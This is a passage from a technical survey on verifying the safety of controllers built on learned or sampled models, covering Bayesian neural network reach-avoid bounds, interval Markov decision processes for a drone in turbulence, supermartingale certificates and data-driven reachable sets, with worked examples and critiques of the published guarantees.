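P[ safe for N steps ] ≥ 1 − η − βN

To check the condition on β, they divided the safe set into regions and computed linear bounds on g in each.

| Plant | Hidden layers × neurons | Regions | Guaranteed probability | Run time (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 2 states | 1 × 64 | 480 | 0.995 | 0.4 |
| Pendulum, 2 states | 5 × 64 | 1,920 | 0.492 | 6.3 |
| Cart and pole, 4 states | 2 × 128 | 3,840 | 0.331 | 225 |
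| Husky wheeled robot, 4 states | 2 × 256 | 4,800 | 0.384 | 401 |

The published values of β match these probabilities only if N = 1, a single time step. For the five-layer pendulum, β is 0.458, so the same function B provides no guarantee over three steps. Mazouz and colleagues then added a second controller that corrects the state in risky regions. With the linear bounds, this controller reduced β to one in a million, so a thousand steps lower the guaranteed probability by only 0.001.

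In their Husky experiments, Mazouz and colleagues verified a network that was several steps removed from the physical robot. They trained a plant network and a controller on data from a physics simulator, used those two networks to generate more data, and then trained the network they would verify on the generated data.

Wei and Liu (2021), in *Safe Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models*, use the plant network to choose commands while the machine runs. At each step, an optimiser looks for the command that brings the predicted next state closest to a reference without violating a safety constraint. The encoding of the network is exact. A ReLU neuron whose input z lies between l < 0 and h > 0 gets a variable s that is either 0 or 1, and its output q must satisfy

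q ≥ z, q ≥ 0, q ≤ z − l(1 − s) and q ≤ hs

These conditions force q = z when s = 1 and q = 0 when s = 0. The worst-case solving time grows exponentially with the number of such neurons.

Wei and Liu trained their networks on a four-state vehicle model and tuned the safety constraint so that a safe command would always exist. The vehicle then completed all 100 random collision-avoidance tasks without a violation. They ran these tasks on the learned network itself to keep model error out of the results, and they warn that the commands may be unsafe for the actual dynamics.

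A more accurate network also takes longer to solve. Going from two layers of 50 neurons to three layers of 100 cut the average prediction error from 0.275 to 0.138, but raised the time per command from 0.03 to 1.65 s. *Real-Time Safe Control of Neural Network Dynamic Models with Sound Approximation* (2024) replaces the exact encoding with a looser one that is 10 to 100 times faster. The looser encoding can mispredict the network's output, which led to a collision under the ordinary safety constraint. The method therefore enforces safety for the worst prediction the encoding allows.

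### A distribution over weights

When data are scarce, many sets of weights fit them about equally well. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over the weights instead of choosing one set. Training starts from a prior distribution and uses Bayes' rule to turn it into a posterior, which gives more probability to weights that fit the data better. Each weight vector w defines a candidate plant model, and the candidates' predictions tend to be similar where data are plentiful and to differ elsewhere.

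Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a typical network. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo approximates it with sampled weight vectors, while variational inference fits a simpler distribution, usually a Gaussian.

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks*, compute a lower bound on the probability that such a model reaches a goal within N steps without first entering an unsafe state. Predicting forwards is awkward, because after one step the state is itself random and its distribution has no convenient formula. They work backwards from the goal instead. Let V_k(x) be the probability of success from state x at step k. It is 1 in the goal and 0 in unsafe states. At the last step it is also 0 everywhere else, and at earlier steps

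V_k(x) = average of V_{k+1} over the possible next states

To cover infinitely many states, the method divides the state space into small cells and computes a number K_k(q) that is no larger than V_k anywhere in cell q. For a cell outside the goal, it first picks a threshold t, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a weight vector from the posterior and widen every weight into an interval, which gives a box of weights.
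2. Push the whole cell, every command the controller might issue there and the whole box of weights through the network with interval arithmetic. Add a noise range that holds 99% of the noise in each state variable.
3. Accept the box of weights if K_{k+1} is at least t in every cell that the result touches.
4. Repeat for many draws and add up the posterior probability P of the accepted boxes, counting overlaps once.

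With n state variables, the bound is

K_k(q) = t × 0.99ⁿ × P

Suppose the network has a single weight w and predicts the next state as wx. If w is between 0.7 and 0.9, x is between 1.0 and 1.2, and the noise range is ±0.05, the next state lies between 0.65 and 1.13. If every cell in that range has a bound of at least 0.9, the method accepts this box of weights. If the accepted boxes together contain 95% of the posterior probability, the new bound is 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.85.

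The bound is sound because the calculation counts every case it can't resolve as a failure, including rejected weights and rare noise. These losses compound with each step. With four states, the noise factor alone is 0.96 per step, so the bound for a cell ten steps from the goal can't exceed 0.67, however good the controller is.

### Certified and simulated success

The main benchmark is a simulated puck that two forces push around obstacles on a plane. Its state consists of two positions and two velocities. For the simplest obstacle layout, v1, Wicker and colleagues collected 15 rounds of 20 runs, each of up to 25 steps, which gave at most 7,500 transitions in addition to an initial random sample. The network had one hidden layer of 50 neurons, and the grid for v1 had 30,625 cells.

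They certified a policy learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, and then one synthesised by trying 100 commands in each cell and keeping the command with the highest lower bound.

| Layout | Policy | Success in simulated runs | Average lower bound, all cells | Cells with a bound above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1, one obstacle | learned | 0.79 | 0.21 | 64% |
| v1, one obstacle | synthesised | 0.94 | 0.79 | 81% |
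| v2, three obstacles | learned | 0.81 | 0.19 | 48% |
| v2, three obstacles | synthesised | 0.94 | 0.60 | 62% |
| Zigzag, five triangles | learned | 0.82 | 0.19 | 19% |
| Zigzag, five triangles | synthesised | 1.00 | 0.71 | 91% |

Training took about ten minutes, certification over 50 steps took about six hours on 90 logical processor cores, and synthesis took about eight hours. The average bound for the synthesised policy in v1 is hard to reconcile with the formula. It is about 0.98 over the cells with a bound above zero, but no cell outside the goal can exceed 0.96, so more than a third of the cells averaged would have to lie in the goal.

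*Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, compares certified and simulated success more directly. It reports 100 simulated runs for each of three plants and averages the lower bound on success probability over the cells where the runs started. With synthesised policies, the puck succeeded in 99% of runs against a bound of 0.96, a hovercraft in 100% against 0.97, and a car in 100% against 0.86. But these were runs of the Bayesian network, so the comparison measures how loose the bound is, not how well the network matches a plant.

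For a simulated car robot with more than 20 states, a full grid would be far too large, so the 2021 paper certified only that the next step would not take the robot away from its goal. In the later paper, the average bound also depended on the network's depth, falling from 0.81 with one hidden layer to 0.62 with three. Drawing more weight samples raised the three-layer bound to 0.87 but took 1.5 times as long.

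### How one-step errors grow

To transfer any of these proofs to a machine, engineers need a bound on how much the network's predictions can differ from the plant's behavior. Let G(x) be the plant's true next state from state x under the controller, and let g(x) be the network's prediction. Suppose G(x) and g(x) differ by at most ε at every state the machine visits, and that g has Lipschitz constant L, so two states a distance d apart lead to predictions at most Ld apart.

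Start the machine and the model in the same state and call their states after k steps x(k) and z(k). The triangle inequality gives

|x(k+1) − z(k+1)| ≤ |G(x(k)) − g(x(k))| + |g(x(k)) − g(z(k))| ≤ ε + L|x(k) − z(k)|

The gap is therefore at most ε after one step, ε(1 + L) after two, and after k steps

gap ≤ ε(1 + L + … + L^(k−1)) = ε(L^k − 1)/(L − 1)

For L = 1 the sum is simply kε. With ε = 0.01, the bounds are:

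| L | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.088 | 0.099 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 0.26 | 1.87 | 455 |

If L is below 1, the gap never exceeds ε/(1 − L), the same formula as for the scalar loop with a bounded disturbance. The 455 shows only that the formula has stopped being useful, and the real error may not get that large. L also depends on how engineers measure distance. A stable loop can have L above 1 in ordinary distance and below 1 if they weight position and velocity differently.

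Engineers can compute an upper limit on L from the network's weights, without using the plant. They can often avoid L altogether by treating the model error as a disturbance of size ε. In the method of Mazouz and colleagues, that would mean lowering the lower linear bound on g by ε and raising the upper one by ε. Either way, the guarantee would cover the plant provided that ε is valid throughout the region the machine can enter, but none of these proofs provides such an ε.

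### Why test error doesn't give ε

Wei and Liu report average prediction errors, which can hide a large error. A network that is exact on 9,999 test transitions and wrong by 10 on one has an average error of 0.001.

Even the largest error found in testing doesn't bound the model's error at states between the tests. Bounding it there requires a slope limit, as in LoSBO, and closely spaced tests. With four state variables and two commands, testing every combination of just ten values of each takes a million tests.

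A large random test set can support a weaker claim, such as 99% confidence that at most 1% of transitions exceed the largest observed error. Over 50 steps, this guarantees only a 50% chance that no error exceeds that maximum, and only if states and commands occur in operation with the same frequencies as in the test set.

A new controller changes those frequencies, usually for the worse. If the network overestimates how well some commands work and underestimates others, a search for the command with the best predicted result tends to pick an overestimated one. Wicker and colleagues synthesised the puck policies with such a search over 100 commands per cell, and didn't retrain the network afterwards.

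### Networks with a proved error

If the plant's equations are known, the error bound ε can be proved. *Neural Abstractions* (Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, 2023) uses a network to simplify a nonlinear model and certifies a bound on the difference between the two. With a disturbance of up to that size added, the network can reproduce every behavior of the original model, so a safety proof for the network with the disturbance also holds for the original model.

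Neural ordinary differential equations predict the state's rate of change instead of the next state, so the verifier has to enclose the motion at every moment, including between samples. ReLU neurons help because they split the state space into regions where the rate is a linear function of the state plus a constant, a form that the existing tool SpaceEx can analyse. If the predicted rate is off by at most ε and has Lipschitz constant M, then from the same starting state, the predicted and true states differ by at most ε(e^(Mt) − 1)/M after time t.

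Abate and colleagues report that their method performs comparably to Flow*, the tool behind the racing-car proofs, and succeeds on models whose rates change too abruptly for existing tools. *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (2023) adds simpler networks with a constant rate in each region and smoother nonlinear ones, so engineers can trade precision against verification time.

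The proved ε bounds the network's distance from the equations. If the network is within 0.01 of the equations and the equations are within 0.05 of the machine, the closed-loop proof must allow for a disturbance of 0.06, and the 0.05 still has to come from measurements of the machine. The same technique could give a proved ε for the puck's network, since the puck's equations are known, but the result would again be about a simulated puck.

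### Whether the posterior covers the plant

The posterior of a Bayesian neural network contains many candidate plants, which makes it another possible substitute for the missing ε. It covers the real plant only if some weight vector reproduces the machine's behaviour and the posterior assigns enough probability to weights like it. If no weight vector fits, more data can still narrow the posterior around the best wrong one, as happened to the confidence intervals for the linearised pendulum.

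The choice of posterior approximation alone can change the certificate. For the learned policies in layout v1, the average lower bound was 0.40 with variational inference and 0.21 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The two policies were trained separately and weren't identical, but Wicker and colleagues attribute the difference to the posterior. Variational inference tends to understate uncertainty, and here it gave five to ten times less uncertainty than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, so its higher bound isn't evidence that the puck is safer. The supplement to the 2021 paper acknowledges that a flawed posterior can make the certified probability differ from the true one.

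The model also draws new weights at every step, whereas a real machine has the same dynamics throughout a run. Suppose a machine has to stay within ±3, and the posterior is split evenly between a plant that drifts 0.1 to the left at each step and one that drifts 0.1 to the right. If the weights change at every step, the drifts mostly cancel, and fewer than 1% of runs leave the range within 100 steps. With fixed weights, every run leaves it by step 31. Redrawing can also overstate the risk. If 10% of the candidate plants fail at their first step and the others never fail, a fixed plant survives ten steps with probability 0.9, but the redrawn model survives them with probability 0.35.

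Some recent work derives the missing error bound from data. The 2026 simulation-gap functions, discussed earlier with the racing car, could do this for a learned network if the network replaced the simulator. Engineers could also fit a Gaussian process to the network's errors and use its bound as a state-dependent ε, if they can justify a limit on the norm of the error function. In both cases, the safety claim holds only with the same confidence as the bound.

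## Probability of safe arrival for a drone in turbulent wind

Drawing a new plant at every step suits wind, which changes from moment to moment, but misrepresents a machine whose dynamics stay fixed. No controller can guarantee arrival against every possible gust, so engineers ask how likely the drone is to arrive. In *Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise*, Badings, Abate and colleagues (2021) compute a lower bound on that probability from samples of the wind's effect. They don't assume that the gusts follow a Gaussian or any other known distribution, but they do assume that the rest of the plant model is known exactly.

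### From states to regions

The drone model combines three sliding masses, one for each direction, like the mass Hu and colleagues studied. Its six states are three positions and three velocities, and each of its three commands lies between −4 and 4. The drone starts at rest at (−14, 6, −6) and has 64 time steps to reach a cubic goal 4 units wide without entering an obstacle.

Badings and colleagues divide the state space into 25,515 regions and define one action per region, aimed at that region's centre. Three commands can't set all six state variables in one time step, so each action lasts two. In one direction, for example, a drone at rest can move 4 units and stop with a command of 4 and then −4. Stopping 5 units away would take stronger commands than the model permits. An action is available in a region only if, without wind, permitted commands would take the drone from every state in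 that region exactly to the action's target.

Gusts displace the drone from its target by an amount that doesn't depend on where in the region it started, because the commands already compensate for the starting point. Each region can therefore be a single state of a Markov decision process, a model in which every action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. One extra state represents everything outside the grid and counts as failure.

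### Intervals from wind samples

To estimate these probabilities, Badings and colleagues add each of N sampled displacements to an action's target and count how many of the results land in each region. If 25 of 100 land in a region, the obvious estimate is 0.25, but the true probability could easily be 0.2 or 0.3. The method therefore computes an interval. If n of the N samples land in the region, the limits p_low and p_high satisfy

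P[ Bin(N, p_low) ≥ n ] = β/(2N)

P[ Bin(N, p_high) ≤ n ] = β/(2N)

Here Bin(N, p) is the number of successes in N independent trials that each succeed with probability p. The interval contains the true probability with confidence at least 1−β, whatever the distribution of the wind. The proof uses the scenario approach, a method for deriving guarantees from random samples. At the benchmark's setting of β = 0.01, 25 samples out of 100 give an interval from 0.11 to 0.44, and 800 out of 3,200 give an interval from 0.22 to 0.29. The same samples can be reused for every action because only the target changes.

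An interval Markov decision process uses intervals in place of exact probabilities. In this one, a region where no sample lands gets a probability of exactly zero. That is an extra assumption, since with 3,200 samples the formula would allow a probability of up to 0.4%. A 0.4% chance of failure at each of the flight's 32 actions would add up to about one in eight. The other intervals may be conservative enough to make up for this, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

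### Choosing against the worst probabilities

The best achievable probability of success obeys a backward recursion. Abate, Prandini, Lygeros and Sastry developed such a recursion in 2008 for staying inside a safe set, and Summers and Lygeros extended it to reach-avoid problems in 2010. It has the same form as the one Wicker and colleagues used for Bayesian neural networks, except that it also picks the best command. V_k(x), now the highest probability of success from state x at step k, is still 1 in the goal, and 0 in unsafe states and everywhere else at the last step. In all other cases

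V_k(x) = max over u of E[ V_{k+1}(f(x, u, w)) ]

where E denotes the average over the disturbance w.

With intervals, the average depends on which probabilities within them are the true ones, so the recursion assumes the worst:

V_k(s) = max over actions of [ min over permitted p of Σ p(s′) V_{k+1}(s′) ]

The permitted probabilities lie within their intervals and add up to 1. To find the minimum chance of success, we first assign each next region its lower limit. We then give the remaining probability to the regions in order, starting with the one with the lowest chance of success and filling each to its upper limit until no probability remains.

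Suppose the drone can choose between a short route past an obstacle and a longer one:

| Route | Chance of success from next region | Interval | Estimate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Short | 0.60 | 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Short | 0 (obstacle) | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Long | 0.80 | 0.70 to 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Long | 0.70 | 0.05 to 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

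Based on the estimates, the short route succeeds with probability 0.815 and the long one with 0.785. In the worst case, these probabilities fall to 0.715 and 0.77, so the robust controller takes the long route. Similarly, the benchmark drone's controller chooses a short, narrow path between the obstacles in weak turbulence and a longer path around them in strong turbulence.

### Guaranteed and simulated success

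Badings and colleagues wanted to guarantee a success probability of at least 0.75. They started with 25 wind samples and kept doubling the number, up to 12,800. In strong turbulence, the guarantee reached 0.75 with 3,200 samples. The model then had about 24 million transitions, and updating and solving it took about five and a half minutes.

In 10,000 simulated flights for each sample size, the drone arrived safely at least as often as guaranteed. A second controller, computed from point estimates instead of intervals, succeeded much less often than its model predicted. A search for the best action tends to favour overestimated ones, as it does with a learned plant model.

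Figures for a simpler spacecraft-docking problem, with four states and eight time steps, show how the guarantee depends on the number of samples:

| Samples | Guaranteed | Simulated | Guaranteed, 10 times the noise variance | Simulated, 10 times the noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| 400 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| 1,600 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

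The simulated success rate barely changes from row to row, so the extra samples mainly improved what Badings and colleagues could prove about the controller. An existing tool that plans all its commands in advance predicted a success probability of 0.40 under the stronger noise but achieved 0.19, partly because such a plan can't react to gusts.

### Confidence in the whole model

The 99% confidence in the drone benchmark applies to each interval separately, but the success probability depends on all of them. *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2023) bounds the chance that at least one interval is wrong by β times the number of distinct intervals. For the drone, even one interval per action would make this bound 255, and a probability bound above 1 provides no confidence. The benchmark's figure of 0.75 is therefore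 well supported by simulation but has no proved confidence for the model as a whole.

A smaller β would fix this but moderately widen the intervals. The simplest way to count the intervals is to multiply actions by next states, which gives about 650 million for the drone, so 95% confidence in all of them requires a β of about 8 × 10⁻¹¹. With 800 of 3,200 samples in a region, the interval would then run from 0.20 to 0.31 instead of 0.22 to 0.29. Restoring the original width would take roughly 2.7 times as many samples. Badings and colleagues chose β this way for a satellite-rendezvous problem, setting it to 7.9 × 10⁻⁹ to get 95% confidence overall. The guaranteed success probability was 0.56, compared with 0.74 in simulation.

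### Long flights and fine grids

Small risks compound over a flight, as they did in the per-step bounds of Wu and colleagues. A 0.1% chance of failure at each of 1,000 independent steps gives a 63% chance of failure overall. A drone that must succeed with probability 0.75 over 64 independent steps can have at most about a 0.45% chance of failure per step.

Like the grid Fisac and colleagues used, this one grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The drone's six state variables are divided into an average of only 5.4 intervals each, which gives 25,515 regions. Halving the width of every interval would multiply the number of regions by 2⁶, or 64. At the drone's coarse resolution, a quadrotor with 12 state variables would need about 650 million regions. The number of transitions can grow as the number of regions squared times the number of actions.

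The satellite problem also has six state variables, but its finer grid has 158,125 regions. With 3,200 samples the model had 339 million transitions, and with 20,000 samples it did not fit in 64 GB of memory. Badings and colleagues solved the larger case by merging regions with similar chances of success at each step and giving each merged group the lowest chance among its members. This reduces the work of finding a controller but not the number of regions in the grid. *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti, 2024) addresses the size of the model by splitting its transition probabilities into separate parts.

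### Certificates for neural controllers

A certificate can bound the risk over unlimited time without computing a success probability for every region. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, train a neural network V to serve as one for a neural controller π. To guarantee safe arrival with probability 99%, V must satisfy four conditions:

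- V(x) ≥ 0 at every state
- V(x) ≤ 1 at every starting state
- V(x) ≥ 100 at every unsafe state
- E[ V(f(x, π(x), w)) ] ≤ V(x) − ε at every state outside the goal where V(x) is below 100, for some ε > 0

The last condition makes V a supermartingale during the flight, meaning that its expected next value, given everything so far, never exceeds its current value. A gambler's money in a fair or unfavourable casino is another example. A gambler who starts with one coin and can't go into debt reaches 100 coins with probability at most 1%, since otherwise the average gambler would end up with more than one coin.

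The proof for the drone is the same. We follow a flight until the drone reaches the goal or V reaches 100, and hold V constant from then on. The average of V over all possible flights starts at 1 or less and never rises. If V has reached 100 by step k with probability q, the average at step k is at least 100q, because V is never negative. So q is at most 1%. This holds for every k, and the drone can't enter the unsafe set without V reaching 100, so the probability that it enters the unsafe set before reaching the goal is at most 1%.

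At each step, the average of V falls by at least ε times the share of flights still under way. It can't fall below zero, so a flight lasts at most 1/ε steps on average. So with probability 1, a flight either reaches the goal or drives V to 100, and at least 99% of flights reach the goal safely.

Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks. The method can train a new controller, verify an existing one, or adjust one that fails. The earlier paper *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (2021) used similar certificates to prove that neural controllers stabilise two simulated systems and to bound how long they take to do so.

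Checking the decrease condition is the hard part, because it has to hold at infinitely many states. One method checks a grid of points and adds a margin for the gaps, as Berkenkamp and colleagues did for their Lyapunov function. Suppose every state lies within a distance τ of a grid point, V has Lipschitz constant L_V, and one step of the closed loop under the same disturbance moves two nearby states at most L times as far apart. Moving from a grid point to a state in the gap changes the expected next value by at most L_V L τ and the current value by at most L_V τ. It is therefore enough that at every grid point

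E[ V(next state) ] ≤ V(x) − ε − L_V (L + 1) τ

This margin can be very hard to meet. If the unsafe set is 1 m from a starting state, V has to rise from at most 1 to 100 over that distance, so L_V is at least 99 per metre. With L = 1 and τ = 1 mm, the margin is about 0.2, so V would have to fall by at least a fifth in one step from a state where V is 1. A finer grid reduces the margin but has more points to check.

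*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) keeps the grid and the Lipschitz constants but works with the logarithm of the certificate V. In the example, this logarithm only has to rise from 0 to 4.6, so its slope can be as low as 4.6 per metre. With that slope, the same 1 mm grid requires V to fall by only about 0.9%. The advantage grows with the required probability. For 99.9999% safety, V has to reach a million, but its logarithm only has to reach 13.8.

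### When the wind differs from the samples

Computing the expected value of V requires the distribution of the noise. The region method needs only samples, but they must come from the distribution that the drone will encounter. Suppose that the real wind differs from the sampled wind by at most 0.01 in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. In effect, one action in a hundred is then subject to a gust from some other distribution. The probability that none of the 32 actions is subject to such a gust is 72%, so the guarantee of 0.75 falls to about 0.47.

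A certificate's ε gives it some protection. If the distributions differ by 0.001 and V is capped at 100, the expected value of V can be wrong by at most 0.1 per step. An ε of 0.1 would absorb this and preserve the 1% bound on the risk of unsafe entry. But under the assumed wind, the same ε implies that flights end within ten steps on average, too few for most tasks. With a negligible ε, the bound rises from 1% to about 10.5% over 100 steps and provides almost no assurance after several thousand.

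Successive gusts can also depend on one another, whereas the theorem assumes that the disturbance at each step is independent of earlier ones. Badings's published script draws the drone's gusts from a Dryden model, a standard description of turbulence, for an airspeed of 25 m/s and an altitude of 20 m. For these values, the usual low-altitude formulas give a correlation of about 0.8 between head-on gusts one second apart.

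Correlation between gusts can greatly affect the probability of leaving a safe range. Consider the scalar loop x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + w(k), where the gust w is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. If the gusts are independent, x is outside ±1 at about one step in 77,000 in the long run. If successive gusts have a correlation of 0.8, x is outside at about 8% of steps, because gusts in the same direction add up before the controller can remove their effect. Each gust has the same distribution in both cases, so engineers couldn't tell the cases apart from any number of samples without knowing their order.

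The rest of the plant model can also be wrong. If the actuators are 5% stronger than modelled, a drone that should move 4 units and stop will stop 0.2 units too far, even in still air. Samples from a wind simulator don't include this error. Samples inferred from real flights would, but the method assumes that noise doesn't depend on the command, and this error does. Badings and colleagues acknowledge that the original method requires exact values for mass and friction, and they have since extended it to uncertain parameters. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) extends the approach to nonlinear plants with partly known dynamics, and uses samples to learn both which actions are available and their transition probabilities.

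### Guarantees over a set of distributions

Badings and colleagues (2023) left open how well their guarantee holds if the wind's distribution changes by a bounded amount. A distributionally robust guarantee addresses this by covering every distribution within a chosen distance of the sampled one. The recursion stays the same, except that the minimum is taken over all these distributions. Finding that minimum may require solving an optimisation problem for every region and action, instead of filling intervals in order.

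Total variation is a poor measure of distance for wind because it treats a gust that is slightly too strong the same as one that is ten times too strong. The Wasserstein distance distinguishes between them because it measures how far, on average, probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Its guarantees can still require large clearances. If probability may move by 0.05 m on average, a tenth of it can move by 0.5 m, so a drone that would always stay 0.5 m clear of an obstacle in the sampled wind could hit it with probability 0.1 after a single action. Limiting that probability to 1% takes 5 m of clearance, and the risk over 32 actions could still reach 28%.

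Such a set can also cover correlated gusts if it contains the distribution of the next gust for every possible history. If successive gusts have a correlation of 0.8, a gust of two standard deviations shifts the expected next gust by 1.6 standard deviations. The set would have to allow shifts of that size at every step, even after calm air. Engineers can avoid this by adding the current gust to the plant model as three extra states, but the grid would grow from 25,515 regions to about 4.1 million at the same resolution. The drone would also have to estimate the gust from its own motion, so the proof would have to cover the estimation error.

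## Reachable sets computed directly from measured trajectories

The turbulent-wind benchmark used samples instead of an assumed distribution of gusts, but it still needed an exact model of the rest of the plant. Recorded trajectories can replace much of that model. One approach considers every linear model that could have produced the recordings and computes a reachable set that covers them all. Another fits a set around sampled trajectories and bounds the probability that a new trajectory leaves it.

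### A set of models from recorded data

Alanwar, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data*, start with a linear plant x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + w(k) whose matrices A and B are unknown. They arrange the recorded transitions in matrices with one column per transition. X₋ holds the states before each transition, U₋ the commands and X₊ the states afterwards. If W₋ holds the disturbances, then

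X₊ = AX₋ + BU₋ + W₋

Nobody knows W₋, but each of its columns lies in a known noise zonotope. Together, these zonotopes define a matrix zonotope M_w, which has the same form as an ordinary zonotope except that its centre and generators are matrices. Solving for A and B with every W₋ in M_w gives a second matrix zonotope, which contains every model consistent with the data:

M_Σ = (X₊ − M_w) [X₋; U₋]†

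Here [X₋; U₋] is X₋ stacked above U₋, and † denotes the pseudoinverse, a generalised inverse for matrices that aren't square. The formula requires the stacked matrix to have full row rank, which is n + p for n states and p commands. Data recorded under u = −0.5x don't meet this requirement, because the row of commands is a multiple of the row of states. If the matrix has full row rank but is close to losing it, the pseudoinverse has large entries, and the set of models is therefore large.

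The two transitions used earlier for set-membership estimation show how the formula works. With x(k+1) = ax(k) + w(k) and |w| ≤ 0.1, the state moved from 1 to 0.85 and from 2 to 1.7. The pseudoinverse of the row (1, 2) is the column (0.2, 0.4), so

a = 0.2(0.85 − w₁) + 0.4(1.7 − w₂) = 0.85 − 0.2w₁ − 0.4w₂

This puts a between 0.79 and 0.91, whereas the exact range is 0.8 to 0.9. The computed range is wider because the formula lets w₁ and w₂ vary independently, even though some pairs are impossible. If both were 0.1, the first transition would require a = 0.75 and the second a = 0.8. Alanwar and colleagues therefore also define a constrained matrix zonotope, which adds equations that exclude such pairs. Here the equation is w₂ = 2w₁, which restores the exact range.

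Repeating a test doesn't shrink the unconstrained set. After 100 tests from x = 1, its range for a is still 0.2 wide, compared with an average of 0.004 for the exact set. Tests from x = 2 would halve the unconstrained set's width to 0.1, because the same noise is then smaller relative to the state.

### Propagating states through every model

The reachable set follows from applying all the models to all the current states and commands:

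R(k+1) = M_Σ(R(k) × U(k)) + Z_w

U(k) is the set of possible commands and Z_w is the noise zonotope. In the scalar example, if x starts between 0.9 and 1.1, the next state lies between about 0.60 and 1.10. Knowing that a is exactly 0.85 would narrow this range by about a quarter, to between 0.665 and 1.035.

The recursion is sound but discards two kinds of information. It lets the model change from step to step, although the real matrices are fixed. It also pairs every state with every command, which suits a planned command sequence better than a feedback controller, whose commands depend on the state.

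The linear test plant has five states and one command. Alanwar and colleagues simulated three runs of ten steps each, with noise of up to 0.005 in each state, and compared the results with the reachable set of the true model.

| Method | Run time | Size of the computed set |
|---|---|---|
| True model | 0.007 s | reference |
| Matrix zonotope | 0.008 s | largest |
| Constrained matrix zonotope | 12.5 s | smaller |
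| Constrained, with known decoupling | 19.5 s | smallest of the three |

All three data-driven sets contained the reference set. The paper compares their sizes in plots but doesn't give volumes. The last method also used prior knowledge about which states barely influence one another. A standard identification method with a two-standard-deviation margin gave much larger sets than the matrix zonotope.

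As printed, the noise zonotope in this test has a single generator, so each disturbance shifts all five states by the same amount. This noise is milder than independent noise in each state, which would take five generators and enlarge the reachable sets.

Sensor noise is harder to include because its effect on the data depends on the unknown matrix A. In their example, Alanwar and colleagues calculated the bound on this effect from the true A. They also offer a practical method that needs only a bound on the sensor noise itself. This method gave the smallest sets in the same example, but its guarantee holds only if the recordings happen to include the most extreme errors.

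### Willems' fundamental lemma

The rank condition is related to Willems' fundamental lemma, which Willems and colleagues published in 2005. The lemma states that one sufficiently varied run of a noise-free linear plant contains enough information to reproduce every other run. For example, suppose a plant follows x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + u(k), and a constant command of 1 takes it from 0 to 1 and then to 1.5. Adding the first transition to twice the second correctly predicts, without using the coefficient 0.5, that a state of 2 and a command of 3 lead to a state of 4.

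Engineers can use the lemma to determine in advance which inputs are varied enough. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), the plant must be controllable, meaning that commands can steer it between any two states. To reproduce runs of L steps, the input must also be persistently exciting of order L + n. This means that its stretches of L + n successive commands can be combined into any command sequence of that length. Yu, Talebi and colleagues (2021) show in *On Controllability and Persistency of Excitation in Data-Driven Control* that both conditions can be relaxed.

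Noise makes the reconstruction inexact. If a disturbance had changed the recorded 1.5 to 1.6, the prediction would be 4.2 instead of 4. The matrix zonotope accounts for such errors by including the models that result from every disturbance that could have affected the recording.

### Nonlinear plants and the Lipschitz constant

If the plant's equations are polynomials of known maximum degree, the same formula can bound their coefficients when terms such as x₁² replace the states in the data matrix. Alanwar and colleagues tested this on a two-state plant with 140 recorded transitions and noise of at most 0.00007. The basic version took 0.03 s, compared with 2.7 s for a model-based tool.

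Assuming that equations of unknown form are linear can give a false result. For a simulated chemical reactor, the set from the linear method did not contain the model-based reachable set. Alanwar and colleagues therefore fit a new linear model at each step, around the centre of the current set, and treat that model's error as a disturbance. The largest residuals in the data bound this disturbance at the recorded points.

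Between recorded points, the method relies on a Lipschitz constant L for the plant function f. If every state-command pair the plant can reach lies within a distance r of a recorded pair, f changes by at most Lr between them. The fitted model, with slope M, changes by up to Mr over the same distance, so a safe margin is (L + M)r. The published algorithm adds only Lr/2, and the proof omits the change in the fitted model. With L = 1, M = 0.8 and r = 0.1, the safe margin is 0.18, but the algorithm adds 0.05. The guarantee therefore needs a larger margin than the published one, although the computed set did contain the reference set in the reactor test.

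Alanwar and colleagues suggest estimating L and r from the data, but the result is then no longer a proved bound, because both estimates can be too small. They estimate L as the steepest slope between any two data points, which they describe as a good approximation if the data are evenly spread. Without noise, this estimate can never exceed the true constant and usually falls short of it. For f(x) = x², samples at 0, 0.5 and 1 give a slope of 1.5, whereas the true maximum on that range is 2. They estimate r as the largest distance from a data point to its nearest neighbour. This distance is tiny if the data form two tight clusters, even if the plant has to cross the empty region between them.

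Alanwar and colleagues also tested the method on a real small-scale car, using recordings from other drives. The inputs were speed and steering angle, and a motion-capture system measured the car's position. The computed sets enclosed the true trajectory, but each set predicted only one step ahead, so the test doesn't show how fast the sets grow over several steps. The noise bound has only two components, which suggests that the state was the position alone. If so, the model left out the car's heading, which partly determines its next position.

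### Fitting a set to sampled trajectories

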